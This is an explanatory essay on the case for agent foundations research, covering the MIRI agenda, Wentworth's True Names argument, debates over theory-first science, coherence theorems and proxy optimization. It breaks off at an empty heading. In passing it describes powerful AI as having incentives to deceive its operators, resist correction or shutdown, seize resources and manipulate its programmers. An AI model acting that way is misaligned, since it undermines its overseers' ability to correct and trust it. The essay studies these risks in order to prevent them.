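# The Case for Agent Foundations as a Basic Science of Agency

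## What the argument claims

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Much of the work is prosaic alignment, in which researchers take AI built with today's machine-learning methods and try to make it behave well, mostly by training and experiment. A smaller group works on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on agents, goals, optimization and models of the world that isn't tied to any particular AI system. An agent is roughly a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, and the group hopes, among other things, to find out exactly what that means.

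Some agent foundations researchers hold that nobody can make powerful AI reliably safe until a theory of agency exists, though the work can look remote from AI to outsiders. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, without ever feeling that an experiment was the next step. The researchers' reasons are in two texts, a research agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had eliminated its team for this work in a change of strategy.

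### The 2014 research agenda

The agenda exists in two versions. MIRI announced the original, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), in *Our new technical research agenda overview* in December 2014. In a note added in 2016, MIRI gave the revised version's title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). The new title was chosen for a Springer anthology due in 2017 and was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine-learning systems. Some of the wording also differs between the versions, in places that affect how strong the claims are.

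Both versions open with three challenges. How can people build an agent that will reliably pursue the goals they give it? How can they formally specify good goals? And how can they ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that early mistakes are inevitable? In the revised version, the argument that theory has to help with these runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will eventually exceed people in general reasoning, and a system that does so could have an enormous impact.
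2. More resources help with nearly any goal. By default, then, such a system has incentives to take resources that people use, to deceive its operators and to resist correction.
3. It may also find strategies that its designers never imagined, so good behaviour in tests does not establish good behaviour in use.
4. Mistakes could be catastrophic. Testing plus a gut feeling that the system will go on working is therefore too little, and designers also need a formal understanding of why it will behave well.
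5. Researchers can work on one part of that understanding before any such system exists.
6. The normal course of AI research may not supply that part in time, because people may build very capable systems out of methods they poorly understand.

The conclusion is that researchers should start on the theory now, so that it arrives before the systems do.

Soares and Fallenstein support the third premise with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, had to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution.

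The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and that premise depends on what "formal understanding" means. For Soares and Fallenstein, it means that designers know precisely both what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait for working designs, but people can study the first today as a theoretical question. Their model for this is computer chess, where Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that no machine could run in full.

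Six research topics follow from the three challenges.

| Topic | Challenge it serves | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Reliable pursuit of goals | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent, and locate in its model the things its goals refer to? |
| Decision theory | Reliable pursuit of goals | What makes one available action the best, when the agent will in fact take only one of them? |
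| Logical uncertainty | Reliable pursuit of goals | How should a reasoner with limited computing power treat facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet worked out? |
| Vingean reflection | Reliable pursuit of goals | How can an agent reason about a smarter successor whose actions it cannot compute in advance? |
| Error-tolerant design | Cooperation with correction | How can people design an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown? |
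| Value specification | Good goals | How can an agent learn what its operators value, when nobody can write it all down? |

Decision theory shows why Soares and Fallenstein expected ordinary AI research to leave gaps. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning against an exact copy of itself treats the copy's move as fixed, and so betrays. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both cooperate or both betray, and both do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein think causal reasoning is probably still good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. Such a system could act in undesirable ways even if its goals were fine, and ordinary work on capability would give nobody a reason to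 fix the flaw.

They chose the topics by four tests. A problem had to be tractable, with concrete open questions on which people could make progress at once. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification: the authors call that field crucial, but it already had a lively community. It had to be focused, that is, useful for building aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. And it had to be unsafe to delegate to machines. A capable AI could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, because better vision would serve its goals. An AI with incentives to manipulate its programmers is no such helper when the task is to design an AI without those incentives. There is a second reason not to delegate, which is that people who lack a theory of a task may ask for the wrong thing. (Whether AI systems can now do some of this research is a matter for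 the evidence from trained systems.)

The test of focus was the most contested. Soares and Fallenstein report that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory. They concede that progress on these topics might help anyone build intelligent systems, but reply that it would help markedly with building aligned ones. The four tests are meant to identify problems worth working on early, which is a lower bar than showing that alignment would fail without a solution.

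### From human labels to True Names

Wentworth starts somewhere else, with a plan that he calls obvious and stupid. People label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, is his example. His argument then goes like this:

1. People sometimes label bad things as good. Training on their labels selects for whatever looks good to them.
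2. Even with perfect labels, a system may learn a target that matches the labels in training and departs from them elsewhere. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people use condoms.
3. In both cases the system ends up optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its makers want, and its results look fine at first glance.
4. Once a proxy becomes the target of optimization, it stops tracking what it stood for. This is Goodhart's law.
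5. Powerful AI will apply a great deal of optimization pressure, meaning that it will search hard and widely for whatever scores best. Roughly adequate proxies will therefore break, under this plan and under others.
6. Some concepts have mathematical formulations that do not break under such pressure. Wentworth calls these True Names.
7. People who look for the True Names of the concepts that alignment needs soon find themselves looking for those of the parts of agency.

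A True Name could help with each of the two failures. To address faulty labels, researchers might find the True Name of human values, of a "pointer" from which a system could derive those values, or of a substitute such as corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. To detect a wrongly learned target, they would want the True Names of "optimizer" and "goal", so that they could inspect a trained system directly for an optimizer with a goal its makers did not intend.

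The seventh step is the least obvious, as a reader noted in the comments below the essay, asking why a search for human values should lead to anything beyond goals, and not to ethics. Wentworth answered with an imagined conversation about two people who both want an apple. One might express "want" mathematically with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Standard theory takes the function's inputs from the person's model of the world, so one needs an account of world models, and then an account of what makes some variable in that model stand for an actual apple. This reasoning leads to the essay's list: optimization, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals (what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise) and embeddedness (the agent's being part of the world it models). Another commenter suspected pedantry, since a toy apple whose only property is its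 owner would be enough for the philosopher's question. That objection is fair for a toy problem, but the simplification does not help with a system that acts on real apples.

The argument depends on its sixth step, that not every formulation is a leaky proxy, because otherwise there would be nothing to look for. Wentworth gives an example from security in which engineers design a device so that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information, the adversary could not have learned anything from the radio signal, however clever the method.

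The following example, which is not from the essay, shows how a leaked signal can reveal information about an internal signal without being correlated with it. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, which equals X³, so the covariance and correlation are both zero. Y still reveals a lot about X, because X must be 0 if Y is 0, and X must be −1 or 1 if Y is 1, which leaves only the sign unknown.

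Mutual information counts this. Its formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It equals the uncertainty about X before anyone sees Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Before, there are three equally likely values, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Afterwards, one bit remains in two cases out of three, or about 0.667 bits on average. The difference is about 0.918 bits, more than half of what there was to know. Mutual information is zero only when the two signals are statistically independent, and then no calculation on Y alone improves a guess about X.

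Readers criticized the example on several grounds. One objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that in the physical world it is never exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a failure of generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, maximizing it gives a result within 2ε of the best achievable, because at worst the proxy undervalues the best option by ε and overvalues the chosen one by ε. The arithmetic is right, but the guarantee depends on the bound holding everywhere. Checking a proxy only in familiar conditions doesn't establish that, and a powerful optimizer moves beyond those conditions.

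Another commenter pointed out that the radio signal, the electricity use and the private key could share no information in any pair but still share it as a trio. Suppose the key is one random bit, the electricity use reveals a second random bit, and the radio signal shows whether the two match. Neither leak alone reveals anything about the key, but together they determine it. The essay's showcase formulation therefore fails if the engineers apply it to each leak separately. They would have to require zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken jointly.

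The broadest doubt was whether one example could show that people can escape Goodhart's law in general. A participant sympathetic to the essay suggested judging the claim on a range of cases, and conceded that Wentworth had not argued that alignment is one of them. The same participant offered the defence that the aim is to build systems that are on people's side, so small flaws need not be fatal in the way they are when an adversary looks for them. Wentworth, answering others who wanted more examples, listed temperature, force, probability and causality among the once-vague ideas that now have robust formulations. The one example, mutual information, refutes the view that every formulation must fail, but other evidence is needed to show whether agency or human values can also be formulated robustly.

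### The strong claim and the weak claim

These texts contain two claims. The strong claim is that researchers will not succeed in aligning powerful AI unless they first answer the foundational questions of agency. The weak claim is that answering these questions would make success more likely, so some people should work on them.

The stated aim of the 2014 agenda is the weak claim, that the research "will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future". Both versions use this wording, but MIRI's web page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has "could make it easier". Later in the original, Soares and Fallenstein made a stronger claim, that for applications where mistakes can kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first". In the revised version, only "certain theoretical insights" must come first. Similarly, in the text MIRI quoted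 at the launch, a solid theoretical understanding is "necessary" for confidence in a system, but in the revision and in the original as MIRI now hosts it, the word is "important".

The revision is softer only in places. It adds that aligned systems have "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those of misaligned ones, and it keeps the judgment that people probably can't align systems built from poorly understood heuristics. Both versions also allow that trusted early AI systems could do part of the work, so even on the strong reading people need only enough theory to build those systems.

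The agenda's main argument does not establish the strong claim by itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people need formal understanding to become *confident* that a system is aligned, but a system could be aligned without anyone having good grounds for confidence in it. Reaching the strong claim requires adding that developers who lack such grounds will probably fail, and premises 2 and 3 are the authors' reasons for thinking so.

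Wentworth's essay has the same gap, and he addresses it openly. He sets out to explain why some people hold the strong claim, that foundational questions "must be solved" before substantive progress on alignment is likely. He grants that researchers might find a working method by accident, as people got good nails from markets and secure messages from one-time pads before anyone had the mathematics. He gives two replies. The first is that the failures he describes initially look fine, so without a True Name people would not know they had failed until too late. The second is that there is plenty of evidence that a lucky find is unlikely. The first reply is a good reason to want the theory, which is the weak claim. The strong claim needs the second reply, which Wentworth only asserts here, leaving the evidence for another essay.

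Altair also moves between the two. He calls agent foundations the type of research "we have to do to get a good future", but writes in a footnote that AI safety needs a million people doing different jobs, and that agent foundations is one of them.

### Four ways the research might help

Neither claim settles how a theory of agency would make an actual AI system safer. Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, went through the published and informal discussion and found four answers. ("Highly reliable agent designs" is the agenda's name for work on its first challenge.)

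*Incidental utility* is the most modest of the four. On this view, the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could go wrong, and its defenders need not show that it is better than other research. This is close to the weak claim. As Rice and Manheim present them, the other three all include the view that aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without the research, which is a stronger claim than Wentworth's "unlikely".

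*Deconfusion* means becoming less confused about what minds and agents are, so that people can recognize safety problems and pose them properly. It does not require a finished theory. Demski, whom Rice and Manheim quote, doubted that there is any "true rationality" or true notion of intelligence, but worked on agent foundations anyway because safety work seemed fairly hopeless amid so much confusion. A researcher can hold this view without expecting to find any True Names. The standard reply is that other work, including experiments on machine-learning systems, also makes people less confused.

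The remaining two require a precise theory. Under *precise specification*, the theory would let people build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Under *prediction*, it would let them say roughly what any agent will do, including one whose workings are opaque. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logic, where P(x) means that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, while prediction needs one that makes it true for all of them.

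A recipe for building a well-understood agent may come too late to matter if developers reach powerful AI by other methods first. Rice and Manheim find this objection implicit in a 2017 critique by Daniel Dewey, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. A predictive theory would still apply to whatever the developers had built, but it is much harder to get. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for a predictive theory, but Wentworth had. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws to quantum mechanics but lets people calculate things they could never work out particle by particle.

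## Evidence from the history of science and engineering

People have built many complicated and dangerous things, some with a theory of how they worked and others without one. Supporters and critics of agent foundations both cite these cases when arguing about whether theory has to come first for AI.

### Theory first

The main precedent that Soares and Fallenstein offer is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that seemed to play chess, and argued that no machine could do so. He compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one player's move did, the opponent's would not. Poe concluded that a thinking being had to be behind the moves. (He was right about the Turk, which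 had a man hidden inside.)

Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess programs contains the idea that Poe lacked. A program can treat the game as a tree that branches at every legal move and reply until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from the ends, choosing the best branch on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the branch that is worst for the program. Applied to a position, this rule determines the move. No computer can build the full tree, so practical programs search part of it and estimate the rest. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in such an estimate without knowing about the full tree.

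The point about chess is fair, but chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* argues that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into working devices, and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. Shannon's problem was mostly of the first, easier kind, and electronic computers already existed when he wrote. Poe's case also weakens trust in armchair reasoning, since he too reasoned sensibly from first principles and got the wrong answer.

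Wentworth uses the concept of force as a precedent. Suppose someone in 1665 wants an exact account of how hard a thing pushes or pulls. Everyday experience suggests that heavier objects need more force and that a stronger push speeds them up faster, so force probably has some fixed relation to mass and acceleration. The stretch of a spring gives a way to measure force, and Wentworth argues that the measurement is meaningful beyond the spring because force equals mass times acceleration, a relation that experiments have repeatedly confirmed. People work out precise versions of such related concepts together, using the relations between them to check each one. This is part of his reason for thinking that a search for the True Name of human values has to include world models and the other parts of agency.

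The example supports searching for several concepts at once better than it supports doing theory first, because experiment gave people reason to trust the result. Wentworth says this too, and adds that for mathematical concepts such as probability, the reason is usually a proof.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair adds the examples of Alan Turing's theory of computation, cosmology, and the first nuclear reactions and detonations, which physicists got mostly right on the first try. The nuclear case is the closest to alignment, since a first mistake could have done great harm. But those physicists had years of laboratory measurements, and cosmologists had telescopes. Turing needed experiments less, though he too was working nearly a century after Babbage designed a general-purpose machine. Altair accepts that a theorist needs some experience of the subject, and doubts that Archimedes could have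 worked out computability. He thinks people today already have enough experience of agents.

### Practice first

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth concedes the two best-known cases on the other side, where a method worked before anyone had the mathematics. The first begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Competitive markets and reputation eventually solved the problem.

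His second case is the one-time pad, a cipher in which sender and receiver share a random key, K, as long as the message, M. The sender transmits C = M ⊕ K, which flips each bit of M where K has a 1. For a message of n bits, every possible M produces every possible C with the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. C is therefore independent of M, and the mutual information between them is zero.

The security still depends on conditions that a careless user might drop. If the sender uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the two transmissions and the key cancels out:

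C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The remainder shows exactly where the messages differ, which is often enough to reconstruct ordinary text. Mistakes of this kind fit Wentworth's answer to his own counterexamples. He writes that people also got markets and encryption wrong "repeatedly and to often-disastrous effect", though he names no particular disasters. His explanation is that it is seldom obvious which parts of a working method are essential.

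Practice has preceded theory in many other cases. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who defends foundational work, notes that people made cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. AI is another example, and Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, describes its progress as "alchemical" experimentation without many of the foundations that mature disciplines have. Kosoy argues that the success of trial and error doesn't make it the only way, or a safe one. A car might explode so rarely that no affordable amount of testing would reveal the fault, in which case the designer needs chemistry and thermodynamics.

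As that reply suggests, people in the practice-first cases could see bad nails and, eventually, broken ciphers, and they survived to try again. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory, and limit their claim to uses where mistakes can cost lives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a leading critic of the argument, grants that learning from experience looks worse if people must get everything right before a sudden jump in AI capability, though he still wouldn't be convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he did not expect such a jump. He expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to notice problems and fix them. So part of this argument about history is a disagreement about whether the dangerous failures of AI will be visible early.

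### Momentum, fitness and logic gates

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is a concept more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't derive an organism's fitness from simpler traits with a neat formula, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are like momentum, but he thought they were more like fitness. His main evidence was that intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks. The historical record made him optimistic about describing things mathematically in general, but he expected intelligent thought to be harder to describe than most things.

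Kosoy objected that fitness, defined as the expected number of descendants, is precise enough under normal conditions, and that momentum is not well defined in some of the curved spacetimes of general relativity. Ngo answered that one could equally define intelligence as expected performance on a broad set of tasks, but that this would only give a way to measure intelligence, without explaining how it works.

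Shah turned the question into one about engineering. People build their most complicated things in layers. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python can forget about the machine code underneath, because the answer is practically always the sum. A search engine can't be built without logic gates, though nobody could explain one in terms of logic gates alone. Layering works only if each layer behaves almost exactly as predicted, so that the people working above it don't have to keep its exceptions in mind. If ten layers each work as predicted 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten work only about 60 percent of the time. If each works 99.99 percent of the time, all ten work about 99.9 percent of the time.

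An imprecise theory can still help with things very close to it. Natural selection, even without equations, is enough to explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Shah claims that people can rarely build anything two or more levels above such a theory. He expects any theory of rationality to be imprecise, and he thinks agent foundations is too far from its target, because its results would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), the post that Rice and Manheim later made into their paper, calls such steps "levels of indirection" because they aren't quite layers of a single design. Shah is more hopeful about conceptual work on the safety of machine-learning systems, which is no more precise but is directly about the systems people build.

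He also judged separately three claims that he thought MIRI's researchers were unusually confident about. He agreed that people can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents. He somewhat agreed that this would let them build AI that they understand better than today's. He did not agree that it would happen in time to affect real systems.

MIRI later moved closer to him on timing. It left the field after growing pessimistic that the work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). David Manheim had called that kind of conclusion premature in 2023, arguing that powerful AI might take longer than people feared and that policy might delay it. He added that even if prosaic methods can align the first human-level systems, they may not work for much more capable ones. As a different sort of precedent,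 he cited the many machine-learning safety projects that study problems foundational researchers had identified years earlier. This precedent doesn't depend on a finished theory arriving in time, so Shah's third verdict doesn't undermine it, but it supports only the weak claim.

The argument about layers has weaknesses. Manheim pointed out in a comment on riceissa's post that even a precise theory loses accuracy as people build layers on top of it. Newtonian physics predicts less exactly than quantum theory, but engineers can use it because they know how much accuracy they give up. On this view, economics suffers less from having poor models of people than from not knowing how wrong those models are. Another participant noted that designers allow for some transistors failing, so computers keep working when it happens. A theory of rationality with error bounds might similarly support several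 layers. Shah doubted that the bounds would be tight enough to be useful, since most existing bounds for deep learning are not.

An exact low-level theory isn't sufficient either. A sceptic about True Names cited protein folding, where the Standard Model of particle physics covers all the important physics, but people still needed AlphaFold, a machine-learning system, to predict how proteins fold.

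### What biology got from evolution

In his reply to Shah, Demski accepted much of the premise. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered little. He argued that biologists who see similarities across very different animals should want an explanation, which the theory of evolution gave them. In the same way, people who want to understand rational agency should want whatever theory there is, even if its central concept is hard to capture in exact formulas.

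Shah's answer was that Demski had run together two things with different kinds of precision. One is the general theory of natural selection, and the other is the fitness of a given organism. The Price equation, a standard result in the theory, shows the difference. When offspring inherit a trait exactly, it gives the change in the trait's average over one generation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The covariance is 1 and w̄ is 2, so the average beak grows by 0.5 mm, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact. But someone has to supply the numbers of chicks, and working out from a bird's anatomy why longer beaks bring more of them is the messy part.

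Shah agreed that the mathematics of selection, together with genetics, had probably been very influential in biology and medicine, but he doubted that better mathematical accounts of what makes particular animals fit had been of much use. If a theory of rationality is like those accounts, he thought, working on it is a poor way to make AI safe, just as someone who wants to know how antidepressants work does better to study animals that take them. Demski claimed instead that there is an equivalent of the theory of evolution for agents, which no one has found yet. They agreed that the crux was whether people can find a theory of rationality precise enough to build on. That can't be determined from the history of biology.

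Demski also replied with an example from computer security. Engineers there look for a security argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't need an exact model of every attacker. Shah objected that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that nobody could be confident in them if they were a level above an imprecise theory.

Cryptography is probably the best precedent for Demski's side. Kosoy observed that in the 1960s the field would have looked like a messy subject where theory had little practical use. Cryptographers can now trace the security of many protocols to a few well-studied conjectures. Those conjectures remain unproved, and a protocol that depends on a false one may be insecure, but its designers know what they are relying on. For alignment, Kosoy would accept a practical algorithm modelled on an impractical one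 that people have proved safe. Shah was more optimistic about plans like hers, because they are directly about the AI that people will eventually build.

Ngo changed his mind more than once. By 2020 he thought the real disagreement was over how much people can learn about actual AI from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Thinking about extreme speeds helped Einstein, but Ngo wasn't sure that imagining organisms with unlimited lifespans or numbers of children would have helped anyone discover evolution. Demski partly agreed, though he saw recent agent foundations work as an effort to adapt ideal rationality to limited, physical reasoners. Ngo later wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" and was now very close to the realism he had criticized. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. A prominent critic's change of mind is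 notable, but it doesn't add a new case to the historical record.

### Choosing the cases

Everyone in this debate picked precedents whose outcomes they already knew. A critic commenting on Altair's essay made this complaint about theorists in particular, saying that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation might be a rare example of an idea that formalizes well.

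Another commenter answered with a list of successes that began in thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a success rate doesn't measure how valuable the successes were. The critic replied that experiments had been needed to test and correct those theories, and that failed experiments serve to weed out bad ideas. Altair said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years, he did not yet have a theory developed enough to test.

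The commenter is right that a low success rate wouldn't rule out theory-first work, but nobody in the exchange knew the rate for either theory or practice.

A fair sample would start from a list made before the results were known. One could take the vague concepts that researchers in several fields said, at some past date, they needed to make precise for a practical purpose, and follow all of them, including the abandoned ones. The sample might include information theory and the long effort to express common sense in formal logic, which has contributed little to today's AI. For each case, one would record whether anybody found a robust formulation, how long it took, whether it came before the working technology, and whether the builders used it. Attempts to solve similar problems by trial and error would serve as the comparison.

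History would support the weak claim if theory often arrived in time and improved what people built. Testing the strong claim would require looking separately at technologies whose worst faults stayed hidden until wide use, and counting how often their builders succeeded without a theory.

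## Evidence from theorems

A theorem doesn't depend on anyone's choice of precedents, but it applies to an AI system only if its assumptions are true of that system. Researchers have proved a fair amount about idealized agents, and most of the disagreement is about how closely those agents resemble real ones.

### Coherence and goals

Coherence theorems connect sensible choices with expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It applies to an agent choosing between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences never run in a circle. They also assumed that tiny changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing the same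 third lottery into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome a numerical utility and were maximizing expected utility.

The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple again, and is three cents poorer.

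Some people concluded that a very intelligent AI, having no such weaknesses, would be a utility maximizer and would therefore pursue some goal relentlessly. Shah objected in 2018 that this doesn't follow. Take any policy π, that is, any rule that picks an action after each possible history, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π picks, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows policy π gets a utility of 1 whatever the world does, and no other policy can do better. So its behaviour maximizes expected utility even if it only twitches. The utility function is silly, but the theorem allows it because it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has also gone in a circle, but nobody has exploited them if they wanted the trip.

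Shah added that in a world without chance, which the AI could predict perfectly, most of the axioms would impose no constraint. The only real requirement would be that preferences not be circular, and it would be odd if that alone made an AI dangerous. He still thought that people were likely to build AI with goals, but he argued that the reasons to expect this have to come from facts about people and training.

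Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), replied that Shah had considered only what is logically possible, while forecasts about AI require probabilities. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also argued that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits it. For example, an assistant program might agree to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes at $7, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evening visits when it could have had the ordinary membership for $5. Some strange utility function fits these purchases. But if the program actually contains separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then the program or its makers have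 a reason to fix it, and more consistent rivals have an advantage over it.

Grace expects such repairs to make systems more goal-directed on average, because an agent that works against itself wastes effort. She doesn't know how strong this force is, but it evidently hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah accepted much of this. He thought Grace had explained how a system that weakly has goals might come to have them strongly, whereas he had attacked the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. He conceded to another critic that expected utility maximization is not an empty idea if one also knows what a system would do in circumstances that don't arise. He also agreed that the theorems have content in specific cases such as a bacterium searching for food, where it is easy to say which resources are scarce. But that knowledge is missing from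 an abstract argument about an AI that nobody has built.

A more recent reply to Shah is that reinforcement learning grades systems on later outcomes, so training will remove policies that go in circles. This is a good reason to expect AI with goals, but it is also the kind of empirical premise Shah wanted people to state.

One commenter on Grace's essay doubted that anybody knows what it means for a real system to have the internal preferences she describes. The commenter compared utility to a video-game character's health points. Health points have something to do with health, and people can prove things about them, but they would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver.

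The coherence theorems are therefore weak evidence for the strong claim. They support the weak claim more, because they leave open which systems have goals and what those goals are about, which is a question for agent foundations. Kosoy drew roughly this lesson from Shah's objection, agreeing that the existing theorems don't imply goals and concluding that researchers should look for better assumptions.

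### When a proxy fails

Wentworth's argument relies on Goodhart's law, and a simple model shows when the law holds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. For a system that recommends content, these might be ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person can include only some of the attributes in the proxy, which a robot then maximizes.

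If the state of the world settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not have settled.

That is not always disastrous, but a second theorem gives a condition under which it is. The condition, compactness, roughly means that for any given standard, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that standard. True utility then eventually falls below any given level, provided that the minimum of some left-out attribute is low enough.

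The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. Let x be happiness and y beauty. The possible states are those with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. True utility is highest when 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead reduces y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

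Whether this is a failure depends on the starting point. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, ends up worse off. Someone who starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, ends up slightly better off. The stopping point also matters. If the optimizer starts at (2, 2) and first raises x alone, it reaches (4, 2), where true utility is 6. It then gives up both units of y to gain the last quarter of a unit of x.

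Neth finds compactness too weak, because it holds in this example and yet the person who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. That happens because y has a minimum. If y could fall to −10, the same proxy would lead to a true utility of about −5.7. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all the states exactly as x + y does but always stays between 0 and 1, so compactness fails even though the proxy leads to the same bad state.

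Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state where true utility is at its highest, at least one attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never produces the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were.

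In the example, no state with y = 0 has a true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for someone at (3, 3) and fails for someone at (2, 2). Some proxies do no harm. For example, if x + y ≤ 5, with neither attribute below 0, and true utility is x + 2y, maximizing y alone produces the best possible state.

Actual Balance is plausible for human values. People probably care about something that they can't measure, that is not at its worst today, and whose loss nothing else could make up for. This supports Wentworth's premise that a fixed proxy breaks under enough optimization pressure. But the results are about the long run, and nobody can calculate from them how much pressure a particular proxy can take before it breaks. They also concern an optimizer that reaches the maximum, which a real system may never do.

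The theorems also don't show that the remedy is a True Name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions, a person can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy. Each proxy has to consist of the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use, and the robot has to leave all the others alone. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and then trying to build a better proxy. That rule requires that the system let people switch it off and that people notice the decline, but Wentworth's main worry is that the failures will look fine at first.

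### Beliefs about unproved statements

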